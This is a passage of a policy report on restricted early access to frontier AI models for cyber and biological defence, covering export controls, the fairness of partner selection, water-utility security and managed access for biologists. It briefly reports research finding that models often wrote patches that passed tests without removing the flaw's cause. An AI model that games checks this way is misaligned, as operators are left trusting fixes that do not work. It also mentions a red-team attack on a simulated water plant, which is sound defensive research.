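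Two weeks later, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to his letter. All were American, though their foreign employees could use the model too. The department lifted the remaining controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to fix security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to the German broadcaster DW.

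OpenAI faced a similar restriction that month. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 before its release, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the first request of its kind. Accounts differ on who then chose the customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In public, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government (Combs, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026). Its executives told WIRED that they sent a list and got feedback, but could not say how the White House decided (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied having given approval, saying OpenAI had never needed it (Axios, *Scoop: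 Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

If neither side admits to having made the decision, a company that didn't get in has nobody to complain to.

### The complaints

Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, that large firms gained a commercial lead. Google could search its browser for flaws with Mythos Preview while its competitors used weaker public models. Mosk cites scores on the ExploitBench test of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. When attackers get similar models, the competitors' products may be easier to break into.

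But if Google had waited until every competitor could join, the delay would have left the people who use its browser less safe without making anyone safer. The complaint is harder to answer for work unrelated to security. Mythos Preview also scored higher than any other model on a range of coding tests, so a partner could have used it to build new products faster. Anthropic limited partners to defensive work, but outsiders can't check whether they complied.

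Early access gave some security vendors something to sell. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, and Singh points out that smaller competitors were not. The best reply is that a vendor can use the model to protect thousands of customers, many of whom could never use it themselves. This justifies giving vendors early access, but not leaving out a smaller vendor that could keep the model equally secure. Even if smaller vendors get access later, customers who have already switched to a launch partner may not switch back.

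Anthropic also gained from giving early access. Partners built their work around its model with free credits and would later pay for it, and Anthropic filed confidentially to go public only weeks before the June order (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Access also gave Anthropic political influence. The White House had considered an order to remove Anthropic from government systems, but relations improved once agencies wanted Mythos. But Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model to everyone in April, so the net commercial benefit is unclear. The pursuit of goodwill can also help defenders, as it did when OpenAI offered Brussels its own cyber model while Anthropic was withholding Mythos.

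The most serious complaint is that a government could use its choice of partners to reward friends and punish critics. The US government had the means in June, since it worked from named lists and did not publish its criteria. Parts of the government were also openly hostile to Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in April that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. But in June the White House restricted OpenAI as well, which suggests that officials were worried about the models and not only about Anthropic. No company is publicly known to have lost its place for political reasons, but one that had might keep quiet because it would need the same officials' approval next time.

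Finally, whole countries remain exposed. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a study of what these models mean for Africa, finds no African organisation in the programme. It argues that no African government could change this, because an American company made the decision under American strategic conditions. When similar models spread, attackers can use them immediately, before African defenders have had any time to prepare.

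Countries outside the programme get some protection because fixes for Windows or Linux are available everywhere, but how much these help depends on how many users install them. Under the exposure model above, the programme could make a country with well-maintained computers safer and one with many outdated computers less safe, though Mosk found no rise in exploitation so far. Software written for one country's tax office or banks gets no fixes unless somebody with a good model examines it.

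### Telling priority from favouritism

Giving some defenders access first is justified if the same reason would apply to any organisation in their position, and if people outside those organisations benefit. It becomes favouritism when whoever is choosing turns away an equally good candidate for reasons unrelated to security. Microsoft's early access is easy to justify because hospitals, banks and governments run its software and receive its fixes.

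Ee and Kraprayoon suggest two ways to set priorities. One is reach, meaning how many others an organisation can protect. The other is consequence, meaning how much damage a successful attack on it would do.

A major bank such as JPMorganChase has a weak claim to early access based on reach. It published no software flaws in the period Mosk studied, so any flaws it fixed were probably in its own systems. Its claim based on consequence is strong, because a failure at a bank of that size could spread to others. But other very large banks and the Federal Reserve could make the same argument. Admitting JPMorganChase first would be fair if it had better security or agreed to test the programme for the rest. Anthropic hasn't said why it chose this bank. Schaefer reports that other top US banks had access by May, which limited any advantage.

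Rival AI developers are a harder case. Google competes with Anthropic in AI, but it also makes Chrome and Android, so it qualifies because so many people use its software. Singh notes that OpenAI and Meta were missing from the programme. An attack on OpenAI could expose millions of people's conversations or the weights of a powerful model, so OpenAI has a reasonable claim to access. But it could also use Mythos to improve its own models, and it released a comparable one within weeks. Anthropic could therefore leave OpenAI out without making the public much less safe. However, refusing to tell OpenAI about a serious flaw in its systems would put the public at risk to protect Anthropic's business, since a flaw report reveals little about how to build a model.

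A foreign power grid has one of the strongest claims to early access based on the harm an attack would cause, because its customers usually can't switch to another network. Its location doesn't make a blackout less harmful, but it may affect the risk of a leak if local law could force the operator to hand over access or if Anthropic can't verify who works there. Evidence that a particular operator has ties to a hostile military would be a good reason to refuse. A ban on all foreigners is much harder to justify, because it treats a Belgian grid operator the same as a Russian spy. Anthropic could also reduce the risk by having the maker of the grid's control software do the scanning.

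### What competition law allows

Singh warns that Glasswing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. More than 40 large companies share technical information and best practices in private, which could help them align their behaviour in the market. If they agreed to keep others out, a court might treat the arrangement as a group boycott.

The boycott argument needs evidence that the partners agreed to exclude others. Anthropic says it granted access itself, and US law generally gives one company more freedom to choose its customers than it gives competitors to decide together whom to exclude. The concern about shared information is stronger, because the 2015 Act protects companies that exchange threat indicators and defensive measures but would not cover a conversation about prices or product plans.

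European law sets a high bar for forcing a dominant company to share something it built for its own business. Houthoff's *Court of Justice clarifies applicability of essential facilities doctrine* lists three conditions from the Bronner case: the facility must be indispensable, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition, and there must be no objective justification for it. A vendor shut out of Glasswing would struggle to show any of the three, because GPT-5.5 arrived within weeks, other vendors stayed in business, and preventing misuse is a plausible justification. The vendor would also have to show that Anthropic was dominant. Guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in September treat access restrictions separately from refusals to supply, so a developer that already sells its model to some customers might face a different test.

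Singh proposes a business review letter as a remedy. In such a letter, the US Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The department issued these letters quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter could limit what partners share and how long they have the model to themselves. It would make a later lawsuit less likely but would not prevent one.

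### Remedies for unfair selection

Publishing the selection criteria is the easiest remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish eligibility rules, but the rules don't cover how the companies choose between qualified applicants when places or staff are short. The US government has published nothing about its own part in the choice. Detailed criteria could help a criminal write a convincing application. Developers could avoid this by instead publishing totals, such as how many organisations applied and were accepted from each sector and country. Outsiders could then see whether small vendors were routinely rejected.

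An appeal would help an applicant rejected by mistake. At Anthropic, such an applicant can reapply after seven days, but reapplying isn't much use if the same person reviews the application in the same way. An appeal needs a different reviewer and a short deadline, because a 30-day process would use up a quarter of a four-month head start. If the government's objection were based on secret intelligence, the reviewer would also need permission to see it. During the appeal, the developer could scan the applicant's code and send back the results.

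Having an independent body choose members would directly address the conflict of interest. Anthropic suggested in April that "an independent, third-party body" might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing's, though it did not propose letting that body choose members. It has since kept selection in-house, with government vetting for the highest tier. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) mentions an international committee modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but says that current politics favour an arms race. No such body could override an export order. It would also need technical staff who don't work for existing partners, or those partners would be judging their own competitors.

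Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that the US government negotiate access for federal agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. This might have spared CISA and the Federal Reserve the wait for access. But it would also give officials more control over who gets access, making it easier for them to choose recipients for political reasons unless they publish their criteria.

A fixed end date would limit the commercial lead, but it might force a developer to release a model before its safeguards are ready. The deadline should therefore end the group's exclusive access, not the restrictions on the public. After 90 days, for example, any defender who met the security requirements could apply. Anthropic took 182 days to reach that point with Mythos, from the launch to the opening of the new tiers in October.

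Shared service providers could help the most organisations at once. Ee and Kraprayoon recommend starting with the security, cloud and content delivery companies that already serve many customers. Twenty providers with 500 customers each could protect 10,000 organisations, and the developer would have only 20 companies to vet. But the providers gain the same advantage over their rivals that Singh complains about. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners and also sold other participants access to Mythos Preview through their clouds. Developers could reduce the problem by admitting several competing providers in each market, including small ones, and by requiring them to accept customers who don't buy their other products.

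## Water utilities, small hospitals and local governments

Widening an access programme helps only the organisations that can use what they receive. Many water utilities, small hospitals and town governments have nobody whose main job is security, and they depend on equipment they can't easily switch off to repair. In September and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced programmes meant to protect such operators. OpenAI mainly offers credits for its models, while Anthropic works through the security and engineering firms that operators already hire. The few results so far come from the companies themselves.

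### The July water attacks

On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (Vicens, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, 2026). They knocked out industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other equipment (Stanciuc, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*, 2026). Within days the attacks had reached seven states (Shea, *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*, 2026). Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026).

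Officials suspected Iran of the Minnesota attacks. A memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but did not directly present evidence that it was responsible, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*.

CISA told utilities to take exposed controllers off the internet. This requires neither a patch nor an AI model, but it can be hard for a utility without security staff. Someone has to find out which controllers can be reached from outside, and perhaps only the contractor who set up the remote connection years ago knows. The utility also has to find another way to do whatever the connection was used for. For example, an employee who used it to check the tank level from home at night may now have to drive to the pumping station.

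A frontier model could help with some of this by explaining the alert in plain language or checking the firewall's settings for a connection somebody left open. Its skill at finding flaws in source code is less useful here, because a small utility writes little software and can't change the code inside a controller it bought.

### From an offer to a working fix

These operators lack what economists call absorptive capacity. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal defined this as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it, and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. A utility that has never employed a security specialist may therefore struggle to judge whether an offer of AI tools is worth an afternoon of staff time.

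For an operator offered a frontier model, this ability involves six steps, starting with learning of the offer. OpenAI held a meeting for utilities around the start of September. The participants came from 40 states and together serve more than half of the US population, which suggests that large utilities were well represented. A town with two water employees is less likely to have sent anyone.

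Next, the operator has to qualify. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* asks what an organisation protects and how credits would help its team find and fix flaws. Applying does not guarantee eligibility or funding, and OpenAI does not promise a timeline. Anthropic's Defense Access has simpler requirements than its higher tiers, but the utility must still meet the security rules for logins and keys.

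Connecting the tool takes local knowledge. Ee and Kraprayoon write that a hospital or utility needs an internal "trust layer", meaning the know-how and software to supervise a new tool without disrupting operations. A program that reviews code works much the same way at any company, but one that monitors a hospital's network has to fit that hospital's mix of devices.

Then somebody has to judge the model's findings and proposed fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, running with the reduced safeguards that vetted defenders get, to patch six serious and complex flaws. They varied the instructions and sometimes let the models check their work with a validator. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved.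 Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause.

The researchers chose difficult flaws, and both companies have since released stronger models, so today's success rate may be higher. But a patch that looks complete and isn't would be especially dangerous for an operator with no one able to spot the problem. Mierczuk and colleagues recommend supervision by skilled engineers who know the code.

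The last two steps are fixing the problem and keeping the service running while doing so. Equifax, a US credit reporting agency, had far more resources than a small utility but still failed at the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) recounts how the US government alerted Equifax in March 2017 to a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. Equifax spread the warning widely inside the company and patched its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the breach. An audit years earlier had told the company to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems.

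Losses at each step compound. Suppose 1,000 utilities could benefit from an offer, and an invented 80% of those that reach each of the six steps complete it. Then 262 would finish all six. If OpenAI accepted every applicant, 328 would finish. If a contractor instead took over connecting, judging and fixing, and raised the success rate of each of those three steps to 95%, 439 would finish.

### Why a pump controller stays unpatched

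Operational technology, such as a plant's controllers and industrial networks, often stays in use for decades. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that operators often can't take this equipment offline to install a patch, so known flaws can remain unfixed for years.

In a hypothetical example, a controller reads the level in a town's water tank and starts a pump when the level drops too low. Staff can change its settings on a built-in web page, and a researcher finds a way to log in to that page without a password.

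The controller's maker may not have written the flawed code. In 2014, researchers found a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts internet traffic. The fix was simple, and companies could quickly install it on ordinary web servers. But Murphy and Stone explain that many industrial control systems also contained web servers that used OpenSSL. The makers of these systems had to rebuild each device's internal software with the repaired version, test it thoroughly and send it to customers. This took weeks, and customers whose supplier had gone out of business never got the fix.

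The town's utility has to stop the controller to install an update. The pump won't respond to the tank level in the meantime, so staff must fill the tank beforehand or run the pump by hand. They also need to know that the update won't change anything else. If it reset the level at which the pump stops, the tank could overflow, and if it reset the level at which the pump starts, the town could run out of water. A large utility could test the update on a spare controller first, but a small one may have no spare and may have to wait for the contractor who programmed the original.

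Meanwhile, the utility can protect the controller by taking it off the internet, allowing connections from only one computer and practising manual operation. In the exposure model above, isolating controllers reduces the exposure from every flaw, including those that defenders haven't found. If three quarters of utilities isolated their controllers and attackers had no other way in, total exposure would fall by three quarters even if nobody installed a patch. Isolation doesn't change the share of fixes that users must install for early access to help.

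If few utilities will install a controller update this year, publishing a detailed description of the flaw it fixes could help attackers more than defenders. The manufacturer could first warn customers to isolate the controller and release the technical details later, although attackers could still study the update to find the flaw.

### Organisations at the trailing edge

Murphy and Stone argue that debates over whether AI favours attackers or defenders overlook most organisations. A large technology company can respond to better attacks by spending more on defence. They call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training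 in the past year. The survey covered businesses in general, so the figures may not hold for water utilities or rural hospitals, and businesses with an update policy may not always follow it.

These organisations have survived partly because nobody attacked them. Skilled attackers were scarce, they had to do much of the work themselves, and some feared arrest. Suppose, for illustration, that a gang has a 10% chance of getting a $20,000 ransom from a small clinic. The attack is worth $2,000 on average. If it takes $5,000 of a skilled hacker's time, the gang will choose another target. If an AI agent can do the work for $500, the same clinic becomes a profitable target.

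AI also leaves less time to patch. One of the paper's two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from their public descriptions and the code's change history.

The paper considers several ways AI could help these organisations too. For instance, AI could keep an automatic list of every device and program, which might have found the server that Equifax forgot. But each organisation would have to connect such a tool to its own systems and pay to keep it running. Small organisations benefit more reliably when a software maker uses AI to fix a product they already use. Organisations that wait for an attack before investing may end up trying to hire security specialists at the same time as everyone else.

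There is good evidence that many organisations patch late, but the surge in attacks on them was only a forecast in 2025. The July water attacks partly fit that forecast, since small size clearly didn't protect more than 30 Minnesota towns. But officials had blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for similar attacks on water systems before, so these attacks can be explained without AI. If a state was responsible, it may have wanted disruption more than money, and a calculation based on ransoms would then be little help in predicting its targets.

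Ransom payments also understate the damage an attack does. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread between Windows computers in 2017, caused over $4 billion in losses but earned its creators only about $250,000. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack. An organisation that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing attacks like this. The paper therefore proposes letting people sue a company that loses their data in an attack after failing to take reasonable precautions. It also recommends that governments subsidise security audits, or provide them directly, for smaller organisations that can't afford expert help.

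### OpenAI's billion dollars in credits

Operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time for security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access for water and power operators, state and local governments, community banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers and others with few security resources. The programme, announced on September 3, starts in the United States.

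Pogorelec (2026) notes in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. A utility can't use it to hire an engineer or replace a controller. The credit probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion, since a company normally charges more for its products than they cost to run.

OpenAI wants customers to use up the $1 billion in credits within six months, by early March 2027, or about $5.5 million a day. Split evenly among 10,000 organisations, the credits would come to $100,000 each. At the prices Anthropic reported in April, that would pay for at least five searches like the one that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. A software maintainer might use them all, but a water utility that writes no software would have trouble spending the money on anything so useful. OpenAI would reach its target fastest by favouring organisations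 that already have engineers.

The operator's own staff do most of the work, though OpenAI also offers training and technical help. Its pilot with MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for state and local governments that lost its federal funding in 2025, will give an initial group of public bodies and water systems hands-on help in learning to check findings, rank them and coordinate repairs. This helps with the later steps much more than credits do. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many organisations are in the first group.

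OpenAI didn't say in its announcement what a utility will pay once its credits run out. A week after the launch, it promised every verified government entity Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price, and Daybreak Red on request at full price. A city-owned utility would presumably qualify, while a private utility or a charitable hospital would not. Even for those that qualify, Blue approval doesn't reduce refusals on the GPT-6.2 models.

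The main results come from a much smaller offer that OpenAI made after the summer's water attacks. It gave affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI reports that teams reviewed code and system settings, developed patches and confirmed that they worked while the water systems kept running. This suggests that the approach can work during an emergency with help from OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI didn't report how many utilities took part, how many flaws they fixed or whether small utilities managed without outside help.

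### Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

Anthropic launched its programme to secure critical infrastructure on October 8. It wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that such infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

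Anthropic gives its models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect infrastructure, and those companies find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. The eleven founding partners include the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte, the industrial security firms Dragos and Nozomi Networks, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. A utility that already employs one of these firms may not have to apply for anything or learn to use a model.

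Such firms also know things about industrial equipment that a general security team might not. Dragos points out that developers have built and tested most AI flaw-finding tools on ordinary IT systems, while flaws in operational technology carry different risks and persist much longer. Dragos has a commercial interest here because it sells protection for operational technology, but the pump controller shows why the distinction matters.

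*Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't specify whether partners will get the models free or who will pay for the computing, and that it is unclear how partners will test and install fixes without disrupting a utility's operations. If partners pass the costs on, the programme will mostly help utilities that can already afford a security firm. The smallest utilities, which have no contract with a security firm, would have to hear about the programme, find a partner willing to take them and pay its fee.

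Anthropic describes the programme as a long-term commitment, so partners don't face OpenAI's six-month target. Anthropic is starting with a small group to learn what works. Several partners already use Claude to fix flaws, but Anthropic hasn't given figures.

Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes an earlier experiment with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, whose researchers used Claude to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The work took far less time than a human expert would have needed. A utility could use such a simulation to find out how an attack would affect its pumps, and perhaps to try out a fix without risking the water supply. But the researchers already had the simulation, and building an accurate one for each small plant could cost more than the fixes.

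Anthropic also started a programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in June. Constantin reports that the company has since given models and technical support to more than half of US states. Johnson writes that it has "offered" this help, so fewer states may be using it. Help for a state government doesn't automatically reach its towns.

### Public schemes

The White House's pilot, Project Watershed 250, began in Texas on August 31. It connects water utilities with 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Dragos, which provide free security and AI tools for six months. The Environmental Protection Agency and CISA are the federal partners, and Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, oversees the work, according to *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

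The companies supply their services, but the utilities will probably have to find time to install the tools and act on the results. The pilot runs until about the end of February 2027. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said its lessons would inform a possible expansion to other states and rural communities, but he did not promise to keep paying for the tools in Texas. A utility that drops a monitoring service when the free period ends may be little safer than before. Disconnecting its controllers during the six months would give it a benefit that lasts after the pilot.

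*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) proposes stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, supported by the federal government. Ee and Kraprayoon describe a related suggestion by the researcher Kamile Lukosiute for a national service programme like AmeriCorps, which places Americans in public service work. The programme would train people to set up AI tools and send them to organisations that can't compete for engineers on pay. Training takes time, though, and a utility would need to know whom to call after its recruit left.

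UPGRADE, the US effort to automate hospital patching, is designed around the problem of testing. It brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff, and one of its teams is building digital copies of whole hospitals so that engineers can test patches before installing them on machines connected to patients. The copies are expensive, but many hospitals use the same models of scanner and infusion pump, so a rural hospital might not have to repeat a test already done on a copy.

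### Operators, providers or manufacturers

These programmes put the six steps in different hands:

| Step | Giving the operator a tool | Using a shared provider | Fixing the product at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the offer | Operator | Provider | Manufacturer |
| Qualifying | Operator | Provider | Manufacturer |
| Connecting the tool | Operator | Provider, with the operator's permission | Manufacturer, on its own code |
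| Judging findings | Operator | Provider | Manufacturer |
| Fixing | Operator, for settings only | Provider, for settings only | Manufacturer writes the update; operator or contractor installs it |
| Keeping the service running | Operator | Operator and provider | Operator |

Giving operators a tool suits organisations that have their own software and someone to maintain it, such as a state government or a large hospital group. It is most burdensome for those with the least time.

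A shared provider can learn how to secure one utility's equipment and use that knowledge at the next. AI developers are also building their models into providers' products. OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 such products and services in September, and Anthropic is working with security companies on similar tools. But a town has to pay for the service, and an attacker who broke into the provider might reach all its customers.

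A manufacturer can help the most users with a single fix. Mosk found that software makers with early access disclosed more flaws and fixed them as quickly as before. Makers of industrial equipment had to wait for early access. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that those who chose Glasswing's first members weren't thinking about industrial systems. Meanwhile, Iranian-backed hackers had disrupted control systems in several US sectors, targeting equipment made by Rockwell Automation, which is now one of Anthropic's founding partners.

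Even with a perfect update, most of the work has to be done on site. Suppose 1,000 utilities use the same pump controller, and its maker spends 2,000 hours finding, fixing and testing a flaw. If a contractor needs six hours to visit each utility and install the update, the visits add 6,000 hours. A better AI model might cut the 2,000 hours to a few hundred, but the visits would still take 6,000. Public money for these visits would probably protect more small utilities than the same amount in model credits. During the visit, the contractor could also disconnect the controller from the internet, which a manufacturer's update is unlikely to do.

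Manufacturers have more control over equipment they haven't sold yet. They could ship a controller that refuses connections from the open internet and requires a new password before it starts. Buyers would get that protection without needing a security specialist, but a town that installed its controller last year may not buy another for decades.

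## Early access for biological defence

OpenAI and Anthropic also vet biologists, and give those who pass a model that answers questions it would refuse or redirect for the public. The first users include vaccine researchers, government laboratories and a firm that checks orders for synthetic DNA. So far the companies have mostly announced plans and have reported few results. A head start is also harder to use in biology. Scientists can't design a vaccine against a pathogen (a disease-causing organism or virus) until they have identified it, and they then have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

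### Why biologists had to wait

Harmless and dangerous requests look even more alike in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help somebody make a biological weapon, so when it released the model in June, it used a filter to send almost all biology questions to a less capable Opus model.

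An update in August cut these redirections by about 85%, mainly for health and classroom questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

Biologists therefore got the best model later than programmers did. In June, Anthropic was planning to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1, roughly three months later. So far, defender-first access in biology has mainly meant fewer restrictions rather than earlier access.

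### Who has access, and what they have done

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to selected business customers in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that customers had to be doing legitimate research to improve human health and have strong security. In May, OpenAI added a free programme for defensive projects, described in its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Anthropic set up an equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. At first, selected US organisations could join only by invitation, according to R&D World, but by November Anthropic was inviting life-science researchers to apply.

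| Programme | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | Vetted businesses; US government and allied partners | A specialised biology model |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Universities, non-profits, government-affiliated teams and smaller companies, worldwide | Free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's main models for biology work |
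| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer biology safeguards |

OpenAI's first biodefence partners described how they hoped to use its model. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders, was "excited to test" it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to build it into a system for engineering proteins. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining how AI could help it choose candidate treatments. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, also received access during an Ebola outbreak.

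The best measured result comes from Anthropic's own test of Mythos 5.1, reported in *Made with Fable 5.1*. The model used open-source tools to design binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, almost half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. For three targets, Anthropic reports designs that bound ten times as strongly as the best from public competitions.

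One of those three targets was a protein from Nipah, a deadly virus. Anthropic compared Claude's binders for it only with designs aimed at the same part of the protein, and a competition entry aimed at a different part bound about as strongly as Claude's best. A binder is only the first step towards many drugs, and Axios noted in April that no drug designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3, the large trials that usually come before approval.

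The newest model may add little to this kind of work. On a later Anthropic test of binder design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%. At least for designing binders, researchers would gain more from relaxed safeguards than from access to the most capable model.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory wants help developing a Nipah vaccine and applies through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The person who fills in the form must prove their identity, their link to the university and their authority to apply on its behalf. The research has to fit the university's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

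The university also promises to control its own staff through channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. It must name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. OpenAI relies largely on the university's word for this, but a false answer breaks the contract. If someone violates the terms using the university's logins and a third party claims damages, the university must cover OpenAI's costs.

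Approved work can include vaccines, diagnostic tests, public health, biosafety research and supervised teaching. The laboratory may do only what its approved application describes, and must tell OpenAI if the facts in the application change materially.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for selected institutions with OpenAI contracts. The models give these users more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still block anything associated with weapons. The Nipah team might get specific advice on why a vaccine candidate keeps failing, while the public would get a general explanation. It could expect a refusal if it asked how to make the virus spread more easily. OpenAI's biodefence plan also rules out dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible.

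OpenAI monitors use for abuse. The university must report any suspected misuse or stolen login within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund.

In cybersecurity, a tester needs permission from the owner of the system being tested, but a virus has no owner who could give permission. The AI developer therefore has to rely on the judgement of the researcher's institution that the experiment is safe and worthwhile. Small companies without a biosafety committee may find it harder to qualify for early access as a result.

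### Managed access to biological tools

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a similar system modelled on the checks banks use against money laundering. A research institution would first vouch for its scientists, whom it already vets through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews. The operator of the tool would then screen its outputs and look for suspicious patterns in each user's behaviour. As in cybersecurity, identity checks alone are not enough, because they would miss someone who drifts towards dangerous work.

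The fact that a user is a scientist is weak evidence that their request is safe. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Such research can also have a peaceful purpose, so the operator needs to see how a project develops. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, but a vaccine project can last for years, and a slow change in the work might look normal in any single month.

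Managed access also requires someone to control the tool. Many specialised biology models are already open source, including Evo 2 for DNA and ProGen2 for proteins, so nobody can vet everyone who has a copy. Restricting general models is still useful, because they can run these specialised models for people who don't know how. According to R&D World, Anthropic says Fable 5.1 could make it easier for someone with a basic technical background to make biological weapons, but is not a substitute for the experts needed to create new threats.

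Another option is to restrict the data that developers use to train biological models. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the most sensitive data. These controls would affect future models more than existing ones.

### Why time works differently

Early access helps software defenders because they can search for flaws in the same program that attackers will search. Vaccine developers can similarly start work on known threats such as Nipah and Ebola. They cannot start on a new pathogen until someone finds it, and by then their head start may be over. For example, if a developer released a restricted model in 2026 and rivals matched it in 2027, the model would still help vaccine researchers respond to a virus that appeared in 2030, but they would no longer have a head start.

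Developing a vaccine then takes much longer than developing a typical software patch. The first COVID-19 vaccine authorised on the basis of large trials came about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. CEPI wants to shorten vaccine development to 100 days. Even that would use up most of a four-month head start, and factories would still have to make enough doses.

AI speeds up only some of this work. Suppose a vaccine takes two months to design, then six to test, then ten to produce and deliver. If AI cuts the design time by three quarters, the total falls about 8%, from 18 months to 16.5. Doubling the speed of production and delivery would save five months. In an emergency these stages overlap, so the real savings would differ, but better design can't remove the wait for trials and factories. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that "Biology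 is physical", acknowledging this limit.

Vaccine testing is slow for good reason, because a doctor can't undo an injection the way an administrator can usually undo a faulty software update. Healthy people also have to agree to take the vaccine, and doses, unlike software, can't be copied for free.

Attackers also face physical delays. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, so they can't use a new model as quickly as a hacker can run an exploit. If a comparable open model arrives after six months and a small group then needs a year of laboratory work, defenders have 18 months. A state with a weapons programme would need less time, and Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have such a programme.

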